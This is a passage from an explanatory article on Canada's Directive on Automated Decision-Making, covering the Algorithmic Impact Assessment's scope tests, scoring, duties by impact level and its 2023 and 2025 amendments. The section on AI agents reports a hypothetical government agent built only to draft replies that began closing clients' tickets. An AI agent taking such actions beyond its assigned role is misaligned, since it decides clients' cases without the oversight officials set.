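# Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and its Algorithmic Impact Assessment

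## What is the directive, and which government decisions does it cover?

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the Canadian federal government's rule for computer systems that make, or help officials make, decisions about people and businesses. The Treasury Board, the committee of cabinet ministers responsible for how the federal public service runs, issues the directive, and its Secretariat (TBS) writes the text and oversees compliance. Before putting such a system into use, a department must complete TBS's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (AIA), a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines the department's duties. The Treasury Board amended the directive in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and the current version dates from June 2025.

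### Legal character and principles

The directive is internal government policy that Parliament never voted on, and Treasury Board can amend it on its own. Departments must follow it, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) classes it as a "mandatory policy instrument" in a presentation on federal AI policy. Under the 2023 text of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the duties fall on the Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the program that uses the system, or on someone else named by the head of the department. That text also let Treasury Board respond to a breach with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act, which governs how the government manages its money and administration. In 2024 TBS proposed deleting that clause as redundant because the broader Policy on Service and Digital, to which the directive belongs, already deals with consequences.

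The directive serves four principles of administrative law, the body of law on how officials may use their powers. Transparency means that people can find out how the government reached a decision about them. Accountability means that an identifiable official answers for the decision. Legality means that the official had the power to make it. Procedural fairness concerns how an official treats a person while deciding, for example whether the person can learn the reasons and challenge the result. TBS noted in the 2023 text that the law requires more procedural fairness as a decision's effect on someone's rights and interests grows, and the directive's four impact levels follow the same logic.

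### Origin

The government's white paper *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada*, dated April 2018, covered uses such as chatbots and automated decision support. Later that year Noel Corriveau, a Justice Department lawyer on assignment at TBS, proposed an AIA to machine-learning researchers in *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment* and asked for their help with the questions and scoring. Public distrust was part of the case for an AIA. In an Ipsos poll of May 2018, only 28% of Canadians found it acceptable to use AI to implement policies such as who can immigrate, and 30% to use algorithms to decide who gets government support.

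Corriveau modeled the AIA on impact assessment in general, the practice of studying an initiative's likely consequences before deciding whether and on what conditions to go ahead, rather than on environmental or privacy assessments in particular. Corriveau claimed benefits for the AIA that were already familiar from that practice: better-informed decisions, easier compliance with the law, public confidence, and evidence of due diligence that might limit the government's liability. Corriveau wanted a new format, an electronic survey with public results instead of the usual long written report, so that outsiders could compare systems across government.

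Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board, launched the directive on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). It took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply.

### The five tests of scope

The current version of the directive covers a system only if it meets all five tests in TBS's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated 24 June 2025.

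The directive applies to systems used by a federal department. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) uses the definition of "department" in section 2 of the Financial Administration Act and counts the bodies listed in Schedules I, I.1 and II of the Act, about 97 institutions.

**Date of development.** The department must have developed or bought the system after 1 April 2020, or have significantly modified an older one. A modification is significant if it changes the system's scope or functionality in a way that could affect the decision. Examples include upgrading the system's analytical capabilities, applying it to a different group of clients, and lending it to another department for a different service. Security patches, routine maintenance and moving the system unchanged to cloud hosting do not count. Retraining a model is exempt only if the system's capabilities stay much the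 same, so a department presumably has to check this each time it retrains. When a department significantly modifies a system that already falls under the directive, it must do a new AIA.

**An administrative decision.** The 2023 text defines this as a decision that an authorised official makes under an Act of Parliament or under the Crown's prerogative (powers the government holds without a statute), and that affects legal rights, privileges or interests. In the 2025 guide TBS puts it more loosely, as any decision with the potential to affect them. Its examples are:

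- assessing an application for a permit or a benefit
- assessing whether someone may enter Canada
- appointing a person to a public service job
- authorising a drug for sale
- opening an investigation into someone's conduct

The last example, opening an investigation, counts even though it settles nothing about the person. The person or business concerned is the "client", a term that includes foreigners living abroad and the government's own employees. The directive does not cover policy decisions, because they do not directly affect any particular client's rights, but TBS suggests that departments comply voluntarily when making them. In doubtful cases, TBS refers departments to their own lawyers.

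An automated decision system is any technology that assists or replaces human judgment, whether or not it uses AI. A short list of fixed rules can qualify, as can a machine-learning model. TBS considers whether the system does or contributes to work that would require a person to use judgment, discretion or critical thought. Software that performs a calculation, or applies a criterion exactly as a law or regulation states it, doesn't meet that test. For example, the directive doesn't cover a system that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation limits the program to people aged 18 or over. It likely does cover a system that applies a rule officials based on their own experience of which files tend to be difficult, however simple the code.

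The system must be in **production**, meaning that it is in use, or about to be, with effects on real clients. A pilot or beta test counts if its outputs feed into decisions about even a few people. A trial does not count if it uses sample data or runs in a sandbox where nobody uses the results to decide a real case. A department testing a system it means to deploy should still plan for compliance and test its safeguards along with the software.

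### When an officer makes the final decision

The directive applies even when a human makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's scope guide, it covers systems that decide alone, systems whose decisions are subject to an officer's review, systems that settle an intermediate point before an officer makes the final decision, and systems that only give the officer a score, a recommendation or a summary along the way. An officer who reads a machine-made summary instead of the file itself sees only the facts the system included.

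TBS gives examples on both sides of the line. Paired by type of task, they look like this:

| Task | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | A summary of a client's information, for an officer deciding eligibility | A summary of an unclassified news article, for colleagues |
| Chatbots | A chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action | A chatbot that directs clients to government websites |
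| Sorting applications | Triage by complexity, on criteria the machine defined | Triage by rules in legislation, such as age or province of residence |
| Checking | Estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent | Checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field |
| Recruitment and office work | Screening résumés to choose who gets an interview | Filtering spam, or forwarding email by keyword |

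The technology can be the same in both columns. One language model could write both summaries, but the directive would cover only the one about a client's eligibility. Both systems in the sorting row affect clients, but they differ in whether anyone had to use judgment to draw up the criteria.

TBS also counts a system as in scope if it only presents information from several sources to an officer, for instance by fuzzy matching, which links records that are similar but not identical. This example is harder to classify because the system makes no recommendation. However, it must determine which records belong to the same person, and a mistake could show the officer someone else's history.

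### Exclusions and exceptions

Some bodies fall outside the directive because of their founding statutes. TBS names two, the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes, and the Invest in Canada Hub, which promotes foreign investment. The Canadian Armed Forces are also outside it because they do not meet the Financial Administration Act's definition of a department. The civilian Department of National Defence does meet that definition, so the directive covers it.

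Section 6.3 of the Policy on Service and Digital exempts national security systems from the directive. TBS says its approach to these systems is still evolving, and for now it asks departments to meet every requirement they can without injury to national security. It expects that some could publish an AIA, because the questionnaire is designed to avoid sensitive information. This is only advice, and each department decides case by case how far to follow it.

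The directive excludes research and experiments so that its rules do not burden researchers or discourage departments from exploring new technology. It also excludes systems from before April 2020 unless they are significantly modified. Because this second exclusion applies regardless of what a system decides, an old system can continue to decide serious matters without an AIA. Critics have questioned whether these exclusions leave out too much in practice. Other federal rules, such as those on privacy and security, still apply to the excluded systems.

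A department whose system is in scope can also request an exception to a particular requirement. It explains in writing why it cannot comply with that requirement. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer must both approve the request. It then goes to the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board, which hears requests for exceptions across the government's service and digital rules.

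### AI agents

In May 2026 TBS issued the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which covers AI agents, systems that independently carry out tasks such as retrieving files, updating records or sending messages. TBS tells departments considering an agent to always consult on whether the directive applies. It sets no separate test of scope for agents, so the five tests above apply to them too.

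The scope rules can be awkward to apply to an agent, because one agent may do both in-scope and out-of-scope work. One of TBS's examples is an agent that reviews incoming applications, verifies them against eligibility rules and retrieves the relevant files. Another summarises or flags what is in the files, or makes recommendations to the people who decide. Checking that a form is complete is out of scope, but summaries and recommendations about a client are in scope. A department that combines these steps in one agent should probably treat the whole agent as covered.

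An agent's role can also change after launch. The Government of Canada describes a hypothetical service agent that was designed only to draft replies but began closing clients' tickets during a surge in demand. It also warns that staff may come to treat an agent's rankings as decisions. A department's correct answer to the scope question at launch could therefore be wrong a few months later. TBS advises departments to reassess risks when an agent's tools, data sources or permissions change, and such a change could well be a significant modification under the second test.

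### The four reviews, and how the scope has changed

TBS originally had to review the directive every six months, a schedule it did not keep. The 2023 amendments lengthened the cycle to two years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) dates the reviews as follows:

- **2020–21:** TBS strengthened the rules on transparency and quality assurance, and clarified the requirements.
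- **2021–22:** TBS wrote guidelines on how to interpret the directive.
- **2022–23:** TBS expanded the scope and strengthened several duties. The amendments took effect on 25 April 2023.
- **2024–25:** TBS began work in summer 2024 and published the resulting updates in June 2025.

The 2023 amendments made the largest change to the directive's scope. The earlier text (Government of Canada, 2021) applied only to external services, which departments deliver to the public. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS)'s *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives employment insurance and passports as examples. A department could use software to choose among job applicants or screen its staff without an AIA, which TBS came to see as a gap. In the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), Catherine Luelo, then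 the government's chief information officer, announced that the directive would also cover internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening. New systems had until 25 October 2023 to meet the amended rules, and existing ones until 25 April 2024.

The 2023 text excluded seven Agents of Parliament, which are watchdog offices that report to Parliament rather than to a minister. They include the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner. During the fourth review, TBS proposed deleting this exclusion to extend the directive's protections to more people. The draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) omits it. The draft also adds an explicit exclusion for research and a definition of production, both of which appear in the 2025 scope guide.

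Treasury Board also appears to have adopted the proposal on Agents of Parliament, though the evidence is indirect. The June 2024 edition of the scope guide listed them as excluded (Government of Canada, 2024), and the June 2025 edition does not. However, the 2025 list gives only examples, so the omission is not conclusive.

The 2025 amendments also seem to have given departments a transition period, until 24 June 2026, to bring systems that predate 24 June 2025 into compliance, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, from a firm that sells digital services to governments.

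## How does the questionnaire turn answers into an impact level?

The AIA assigns points for each risky feature of a system, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level. A second set of questions covers what the department has done about the risks, and a high enough score on those takes 15% off the total. The current form, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat introduced in 2025, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 75. The table also gives the maximum scores for the 2023 form, because it remained available until the end of 2025 and many published assessments use it.

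| Area | Main subjects | Questions (2025) | Maximum (2025) | Maximum (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, public scrutiny, groups served | 10 | 22 | 27 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Decision | Type of decision, such as immigration or licensing | 1 | 8 | 7 |
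| Impact | Effects on rights, health, finances and the environment | 20 | 52 | 42 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security, bias | 16 | 55 | 44 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** | **126** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, and when | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 65 | 44 |
| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **75** | **46** |

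Most scored questions are multiple choice, with a fixed number of points for each answer. On the 2023 form, for example, using personal information and drawing data from several sources each added 4 points, while written descriptions added none. The tool is open source, so anyone can look up each answer's points in the code. TBS sets a question's points by judging its significance relative to the other questions, according to Kate Kaye's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024), written for the World Privacy Forum, a research group.

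### From points to a level

Let R be the raw impact score and M the mitigation score. The deduction applies once M reaches 80% of its maximum, which on the current form means 60 of 75 points:

$$\text{current score} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 60 \\ 0.85\,R & \text{if } M \geq 60 \end{cases}$$

The impact level depends on the current score as a percentage of 169. A system with a raw score of 90 and 59 mitigation points gets no deduction, so its current score is 90, or 53%, which is Level III. With 60 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II.

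The deduction matters only for systems a little above a boundary:

| Impact level | Percentage | Raw scores at this level before any deduction | Raw scores the deduction moves down a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | 0–42 | none |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | 43–84 | 43–49 |
| III, high | 51–75% | 85–126 | 85–99 |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | 127–169 | 127–149 |

(TBS gives the bands in whole percentages. The table counts anything above 25% as Level II, and so on up. If the form rounds differently, the boundaries shift by a point or two.)

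No system can drop more than one level this way, and one with a raw score of 150 or more stays at Level IV whatever its safeguards. A department with 59 mitigation points gets the same result as one with none, and points beyond the threshold of 60 have no effect. TBS does not explain in its description of the tool why it chose 80% or 15%.

A department can earn some mitigation points for things it has to do anyway. The directive requires every department to offer clients recourse and to monitor a system's outcomes, and the mitigation questions cover both. Meeting these requirements can therefore count toward a reduction in the department's other duties. TBS says that carrying out the measures required at a given level doesn't change that level, and that only a new AIA can. But a new AIA would give credit for any of those measures that the mitigation questions cover, such as a Gender-based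 Analysis Plus of the data (an assessment of effects on different population groups).

### Who completes the form, and when

The department that wants the system fills in the form itself, twice. It completes the first AIA at the start of the design phase so that the project team can plan for the requirements it will face. It completes the second shortly before production to confirm that the result fits the system as built, and publishes this version on the Open Government Portal.

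The wording of many questions depends on the project's phase. Under the wording in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a team at the design stage says whether it *will* test its datasets for bias, and a team at the implementation stage says whether it has a process for doing so. The first mitigation score can therefore be based largely on what the team plans to do.

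After launch, the department must review the AIA on a schedule it sets and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. TBS suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV and those that affect many clients.

TBS recommends a team from several disciplines. The department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, and TBS advises bringing in the privacy office and specialists in diversity and inclusion. Benoit Deshaies, a TBS official who oversees the AIA, told Kaye that IT departments often ran the early assessments, and that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to do them.

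The 2023 version of the form can take as little as 35 minutes, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page. The tool stores answers only on the user's computer, so TBS does not see a draft unless the department sends it one.

### A worked case: employment insurance recalculations

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system in the employment insurance program list each answer and the points it received. When the department gets new information about a claim, it may have to recalculate the benefit. It has received about 300,000 of these cases each year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic.

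To cut the backlog, the department used its claims data to train a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The model predicts whether recalculating a claim that has ended or gone dormant would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and give officers the claims most likely to need a change. As safeguards, officers check a random sample of the "no change" claims by hand and recalculate a claim if the client asks about it.

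The department used version 0.10.0 of the form. The Government of Canada's release note for the code describes new and modified questions from the directive's third review, which ended with the April 2023 amendments, so the 2023 maximum scores apply. The raw score of 30 is 24% of the 126-point maximum, which is Level I. The mitigation score of 29 is 63% of the 46-point maximum, below the 37 points needed for a deduction.

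| Area | Answers that scored | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Uses personal information (4), draws on several sources (4), interfaces with other IT systems (4), uses the information in decisions about the same people (2), four other answers (1 each) | 18 |
| Impact | Partial automation (2), impacts reversible (1) and brief (1), "little to no impact" in five areas (1 each) | 9 |
| Project | Without the system, service would not be timely or efficient | 2 |
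| Decision | Concerns social assistance | 1 |
| Algorithm | None | 0 |

More than half of the score came from the data questions. The consequences for claimants contributed very little, since seven of the nine impact points were the minimum possible, because even "little to no impact" earned a point on the 2023 form.

The system was also only two or three points short of Level II, so individual answers mattered, and several are debatable. The department described the automation as partial, with the system supporting an officer. That description fits the cases officers review, but when the department closes a "no change" case, the model's prediction seems to decide the outcome unless there is a spot check or an inquiry. The department also answered that the system makes no assessments requiring judgment, which scored zero. That answer is hard to reconcile with the directive's scope, which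 covers systems that assist or replace human judgment.

For economic interests, the department chose "little to no impact". Its worst case was a person who is entitled to a higher benefit but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. The department reported that the model identifies "no change" claims accurately 90% of the time, but did not say how many people lose money because of errors, or how much.

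Employment and Social Development Canada gave little written support for its answers. It used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog for six answers, including the ones meant to justify its ratings for rights and for equality, dignity and privacy. It answered in the data section that the system interfaces with other IT systems, but it earned a mitigation point in the privacy section for answering that the system is closed, with no connection to any other.

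Level I may still be the right result, because the claims are old and an error can be reversed if someone notices it. But a slightly less favourable reading of two or three answers would probably have put the system at Level II.

### Can a grave decision get a low score?

The AIA adds points across areas, so low scores in some can offset high scores in others. A system with full marks on both Decision and Impact and zero in every other area would score 60 of 169 points. That is 36%, which places it at Level II even though its effects are as serious as the form can record.

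No real system is likely to score exactly like that. Software that helps decide about people nearly always uses personal information, and grave decisions tend to attract public scrutiny, which is one of the Project questions. The employment insurance system scored 18 points for data, even though its data was fairly ordinary. With the maximum Decision and Impact scores and its other answers unchanged, it would have scored 69 of the 126 points on the 2023 form, or 55%, which is Level III.

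The current form probably gives similar results. A system with full marks on Decision and Impact needs 25 of the 109 points in the other four areas to reach Level III, and most would get them. Level IV is much harder to reach because it takes 67 of those points. A simple rules-based system that a department built itself, using well-kept government data, might never reach Level IV, even if it made irreversible decisions about people's rights. The formula has no rule that assigns Level IV based on a system's effects alone.

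This doesn't fit well with how the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) used to describe the levels. In its guidance for the 2023 form, TBS described decisions with very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual", but nothing in the scoring guaranteed that such decisions would reach Level IV. In the fourth review, TBS proposed adding the technology, the context and the sensitivity of the data to the descriptions, so that they would match the AIA's areas more accurately. Its current guidance likewise treats reversibility and duration as two factors among several. There is a reasonable case for counting the others, since poor data or an opaque algorithm makes mistakes more likely and harder to catch. But including them makes "impact level" a slightly misleading name for what the AIA measures.

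### Unknown answers and self-scoring

TBS tells departments that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It is incautious for risk questions, because not knowing about a risk lowers the score. For example, a team that does not know whether its algorithm will be hard to explain would answer "no" under this rule, which adds no points.

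TBS doesn't explain the rule. It may exist because much is still undecided in the design phase and the second AIA can correct the result, though the instruction isn't limited to the first AIA. The 2025 form reduces the problem a little by letting respondents answer "unsure" to some questions, such as whether the training data is representative of clients, and requiring an explanation.

Departments also benefit from a lower impact level because it brings fewer duties. TBS tells them to be ready to provide documentary evidence on request. Deshaies told Kaye that assessments tend to be more robust when departments work with the TBS team, though they aren't required to.

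Peer review is a stronger check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* has reviewers consider whether the answers are accurate, whether the documentation supports them, and whether any discrepancies point to a different impact level. However, the directive does not require peer review at Level I, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I can also skip the review that might have caught the error. The remaining check is publication, which at least lets outsiders read the answers, as with the employment insurance system.

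Kaye objects more broadly that people can misread numerical ratings of AI systems, and that the ratings can then create risks of their own, especially when the tool comes with little documentation. The Canadian tool is better documented, since its weights and formula are public, but the reasons for the weights are less clear. Dawn Hall, another TBS official, told Kaye that the scoring is meant to match the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk. That is a good reason to have a score, but it does not show that 4 is the right number of points for using personal information.

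### How the questionnaire changed, 2018 to 2025

In the 2018 proposal, Corriveau called scoring "currently our greatest challenge" and reported that the government had developed two scoring systems, neither of them optimal. The design then had five scoring categories, and an answer could add or remove risk in each. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, a version from before the directive took effect, had about 57 questions and gave a separate percentage for each of five criteria: impact on individuals and entities, impact on government institutions, data management, procedural fairness and complexity.

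The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) later replaced the five criteria with the raw impact score and the mitigation score. It also added questions to the form, which had 48 on risk and 33 on mitigation according to an earlier edition of TBS's guidance. The 2023 form had 51 and 34, after a review added questions about the reasons for automation and about barriers for people with disabilities. The 2025 form has 65 and 41.

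The weights also changed between the 2023 and 2025 forms. The System area rose from zero to 10% of the available risk points, and Algorithm rose from 5% to 9%, while Project fell from 21% to 13%. Decision and Impact together fell from 39% to 36%, so the consequences of a decision now count for slightly less of the total. Consultations rose from 4% to 13% of the mitigation points. The *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), reports that participants had asked for more inclusive participation in the design of automation projects, including by Indigenous groups. TBS now asks whether a department consulted the clients whom the system will affect most.

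For the fourth review, TBS put draft questions out for comment from November 2024 to January 2025, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Consultations on the 4th Review* page links to the spring 2025 text as the updated AIA. Most of the proposals on human rights and disability survived:

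| Draft question, fall 2024 | Outcome, spring 2025 |
|---|---|
| Has the department assessed performance for clients of different gender, age, race and so on? | Kept, with a new question on whether any differences are justified |
| Could the system's variables be proxies for protected characteristics (such as a postal code that stands in for ethnicity)? | Kept, with an explanation if the department has not checked |
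| Have clients, the media or auditors raised harms in the existing service? | Kept |
| Which of seven listed groups, such as Indigenous Peoples or seniors, will the system affect? | Dropped; the department instead names any "equity denied groups" it serves |
| Has the department assessed whether the system creates barriers for people with disabilities? | Kept |
| Does the system meet the national accessibility standard for technology? | Kept |
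| Has the department tested the system for people with a range of disabilities? | Kept, with an explanation if it has not |
| Does the system's effectiveness in meeting client needs exceed its potential impacts? | Dropped |
| Does the use pose "undue risks" to clients, under a proposed list in another directive? | Dropped |

TBS also removed the 2023 form's question about whether the stakes of the decisions are very high, though it had kept that question in the draft. New questions in the final text include whether bias in the training data could lead to discrimination and whether there are groups to which the department should not apply the system.

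The two dropped questions at the bottom of the table came closest to asking whether a department should use the system at all. Most of the questions TBS kept are about what the department has checked. A department that has not tested its system with disabled clients can answer "no", explain why, and still complete the form.

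## What must a department do at each impact level?

As a system's impact level rises, the department must explain more to clients and get approval from someone more senior. The largest change comes at Level III, because an official must make the final decision at that level and above. Other duties, such as testing for bias and consulting lawyers, apply at every level.

Appendix C of the directive sets out the duties that vary by impact level. The rows of the table below are the seven headings of the June 2025 appendix, as listed by the lawyer Mabkhout (2026) in *Directive*. The peer review row gives the rule now in force. Rows marked "proposed" follow the Government of Canada's draft of November 2024, which TBS revised before adopting it. For example, the duty to consult lawyers was section 6.3.10 in the draft and is now section 6.3.12. Departments should therefore check the proposed rows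 against the published appendix. The entries on final decisions and approval at Levels III and IV are the most reliable of these, because the 2023 text had the same rules.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (proposed) | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as Level I | Notice also directs clients to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
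| Explanation (proposed) | General explanation on the department's website | Also an individual explanation with a refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review (in force) | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus (proposed) | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Training (proposed) | How to use and explain the system, at a high level | Same as Level I | Also its technical aspects, with recurring training | Same as Level III |
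| Human involvement (proposed) | System may decide alone, but staff can override it | Same as Level I | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval (proposed) | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

### Notice and explanation

Under the 2025 text, the department must tell clients before the decision that a system will make it or assist with it. The notice must be prominent, in plain language, and given through every channel the department uses to deliver the service, such as online, mail and telephone. Neither the 2023 text nor the draft gives clients a right to have an official decide without the system.

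The general explanation is a standing description of the system that anyone can read before applying. The draft requires it to cover the system's role in the decision, what data the system uses, where the data come from, how the system evaluates them, and what its output means. The explanation must also include the main factors behind a decision and the results of any reviews or audits.

The individual explanation accompanies a decision that denies a benefit or service or involves a regulatory action. Under the draft, it must tell the client the reason for the decision, the main factors that led to the system's output, and how officers used that output. The draft doesn't specify whether awarding a smaller benefit than the client asked for counts as a denial.

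*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* points out, in a discussion of European law, that an opaque algorithm can prevent people from challenging a decision. The draft suggests describing a decision tree or the weights of certain factors, which works well for a simple scoring formula. With a more complex model, an accurate list of weights might still not show an applicant which fact to dispute.

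### Peer review

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, first published in January 2025, allows reviewers to come from government, universities, civil society groups such as labour unions, or private firms. A department can also ask for an advisory board that the Secretariat designates. Each reviewer needs at least five years of relevant work experience, though the department may accept a combination of education and experience, and must be able to get the right security clearance.

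TBS wants reviews to cover technical subjects, such as machine learning, and ethical ones, such as privacy and inclusion. Few people are expert in both, so a single reviewer can satisfy the rule at Level III and still examine part of the system only superficially. This is presumably why TBS strongly recommends several reviewers at every level.

The reviewer checks the AIA first. If discrepancies mean it needs updating, the reviewer should pause until the department has dealt with them. The reviewer then looks at data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the team's choices in building the model, and the department's plans for running it. TBS says reviewers should have access to the model "where possible", and they don't have to reproduce its outputs. A review may therefore depend heavily on the department's own documents.

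TBS suggests allowing one to three months for the review. It should come after the privacy assessment, when the reviewer can assess the actual system and the team still has time to fix problems. The reviewer's report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department can reject a recommendation if it explains why, and nothing in the guide lets a reviewer block the system. The assistant deputy minister considers the report and the department's response before launch.

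The department must publish the report on the Open Government Portal before the system goes into production. If security, privacy or intellectual property limits what it can disclose, it may instead publish a plain-language summary written in consultation with the reviewer. TBS encourages departments to publish their responses too, but doesn't require it.

The department also chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work. TBS treats payment as a possible conflict of interest that the reviewer must disclose. It recommends experts from outside the department and warns that two departments reviewing each other's systems could look biased.

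### Gender-based Analysis Plus and training

In the draft, the Government of Canada asks departments at Level II and above to assess how the system, its data and the final decision might affect different population groups. It recommends data broken down by gender and by factors such as age, disability and race. The department identifies any missing data and must describe how it will address the risks it found. It could therefore complete the analysis without knowing how well the system works for, say, older applicants with disabilities, as long as it acknowledged this.

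The draft requires training for every employee who develops, uses or manages a system, or makes decisions relating to it. At Levels III and IV, the training includes technical aspects such as machine learning, and the department must repeat it to keep staff up to date.

### Human involvement and approval

At Levels III and IV, an official must make the final decision, though a system can still score an application or settle an intermediate point. The draft also requires the department to define clearly what people do during the process. They must review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and be able to override them. At Levels I and II, staff can also override the system and take part in quality assurance, but nobody has to look at each case.

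A Level III system needs approval to operate from the deputy head, who is usually the department's most senior civil servant. Only Level IV systems go to elected ministers for approval, through the Treasury Board. Few systems are likely to score high enough for Level IV, so civil servants in the department that wants the system will probably approve most systems with serious effects.

### Duties at every level

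Before launch, a department must have processes for testing the data and the underlying model for unintended bias. The 2025 text, as Mabkhout describes it, extends these tests to anything that could unfairly affect outcomes or infringe human rights. Such tests should catch problems like one in Britain, where the Home Office suspended a visa system after accusations of "entrenched racism" because the system used nationality as a risk factor.

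The directive doesn't set a limit on bias or a minimum level of accuracy. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, described a similar difficulty in testimony recorded at openparliament.ca, saying that people putting it into practice looked for the standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one.

After launch, the department must monitor outcomes on a schedule to catch unfair or unexpected results and to check compliance with human rights obligations and the program's legislation. The advocacy group AIGS Canada, in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), asked for continuous monitoring instead, along with mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. This would reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring the department to show that a system was acceptable before using it. Safety cases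 are common in fields such as nuclear power and may be excessive for a system that sorts routine applications, but they could suit Level IV.

Departments must consult lawyers at the concept stage. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, this consultation can establish whether the program has the authority to automate the decision and to collect the personal information involved. Lawyers can also identify licence terms that would stop the department from testing a vendor's product.

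The directive requires departments to keep a right of access to proprietary software. Under the 2025 text, a department must be able to examine and test every released version when it needs to, such as for an audit or a court case. The department may also authorise outsiders to do the testing. The directive binds departments but not their suppliers, so a department needs to secure these rights in the contract.

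Recourse means a way to challenge a decision, such as an internal review or an appeal. Departments must provide clients with the recourse options that apply. In the draft, TBS proposed that the options also be timely, effective and easy to access. The directive doesn't create a new appeal, and Mabkhout criticises it for giving affected people no concrete remedy. Directives of this kind generally give people outside government no rights. If a department skips its bias tests, a refused applicant probably can't sue for breach of the directive, but can ask a court to review the refusal under ordinary administrative law.

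Both the 2023 text and the draft require each department to publish information on how effectively and efficiently the system meets the program's objectives. Unlike the AIA, that information can include evidence of how the system performs in use.

### What the 2023 and 2025 amendments changed

The Government of Canada announced that the 2023 amendments would require departments to publish the AIA and the peer review, in full or as a summary, before launching a system. The amendments also strengthened the rules on bias testing, data governance and explanation, and added measures to support inclusion. The 2021 text already required departments to update the AIA when a system's functionality or scope changed, and the 2023 text added scheduled reviews.

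Mabkhout also says the third review, which led to the 2023 amendments, extended notice from websites to all service channels. That change seems to be older, because the Government of Canada's 2021 text already refers to all channels.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) proposed the largest changes for 2025 at Level I. The table compares TBS's published 2023 text with the November 2024 draft.

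| Duty | 2023 text | Proposed in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at Level I | None | Required in every service channel |
| Training at Level I | None | Required, at a high level |
| Approval at Levels I and II | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| Training at Level IV | Department must be able to verify completion | Recurring training, with no mention of verification |
| Peer review | Department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead | No journal alternative; reviewers also examine the AIA |
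| Recovery and continuity plans | Required at higher levels | No separate requirement |
| Source code the government owns | Release it, with exceptions | No requirement to release |

Employment and Social Development Canada's published assessment of the employment insurance system from the previous section lists "None" for notice, peer review and Gender-based Analysis Plus. Under the proposed Level I rules, claimants would at least learn that the department uses a model. They would still get no individual explanation, and no outside expert would have to review the system.

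The final text of the 2025 changes includes new language on human rights in testing and monitoring. Under the current peer review guide, reviewers also examine the AIA. TBS appears to have removed continuity plans from Appendix C, since they aren't among the headings Mabkhout lists. Under the guide, departments should still give reviewers these plans at Levels III and IV.

### A Level III benefits system from design to refusal

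Suppose a department pays a monthly benefit to people whose disabilities raise their housing costs. It wants to buy a model that reads applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer, a use that the Government of Canada lists as in scope. Applying the rules above, including the proposed ones, the project would go roughly like this:

1. The department's lawyers confirm that the program has the authority to use the system. The project team completes its first AIA, and the result is Level III.
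2. The department signs a contract that lets it test the vendor's software. The team tests the data and the model for bias and finds that the model often misreads handwritten medical forms, which older applicants use most. The Gender-based Analysis Plus records the risk, and the team decides to send handwritten forms straight to an officer.
3. An outside expert reviews the AIA, the system and the supporting documents. The department responds to the findings and publishes the review.
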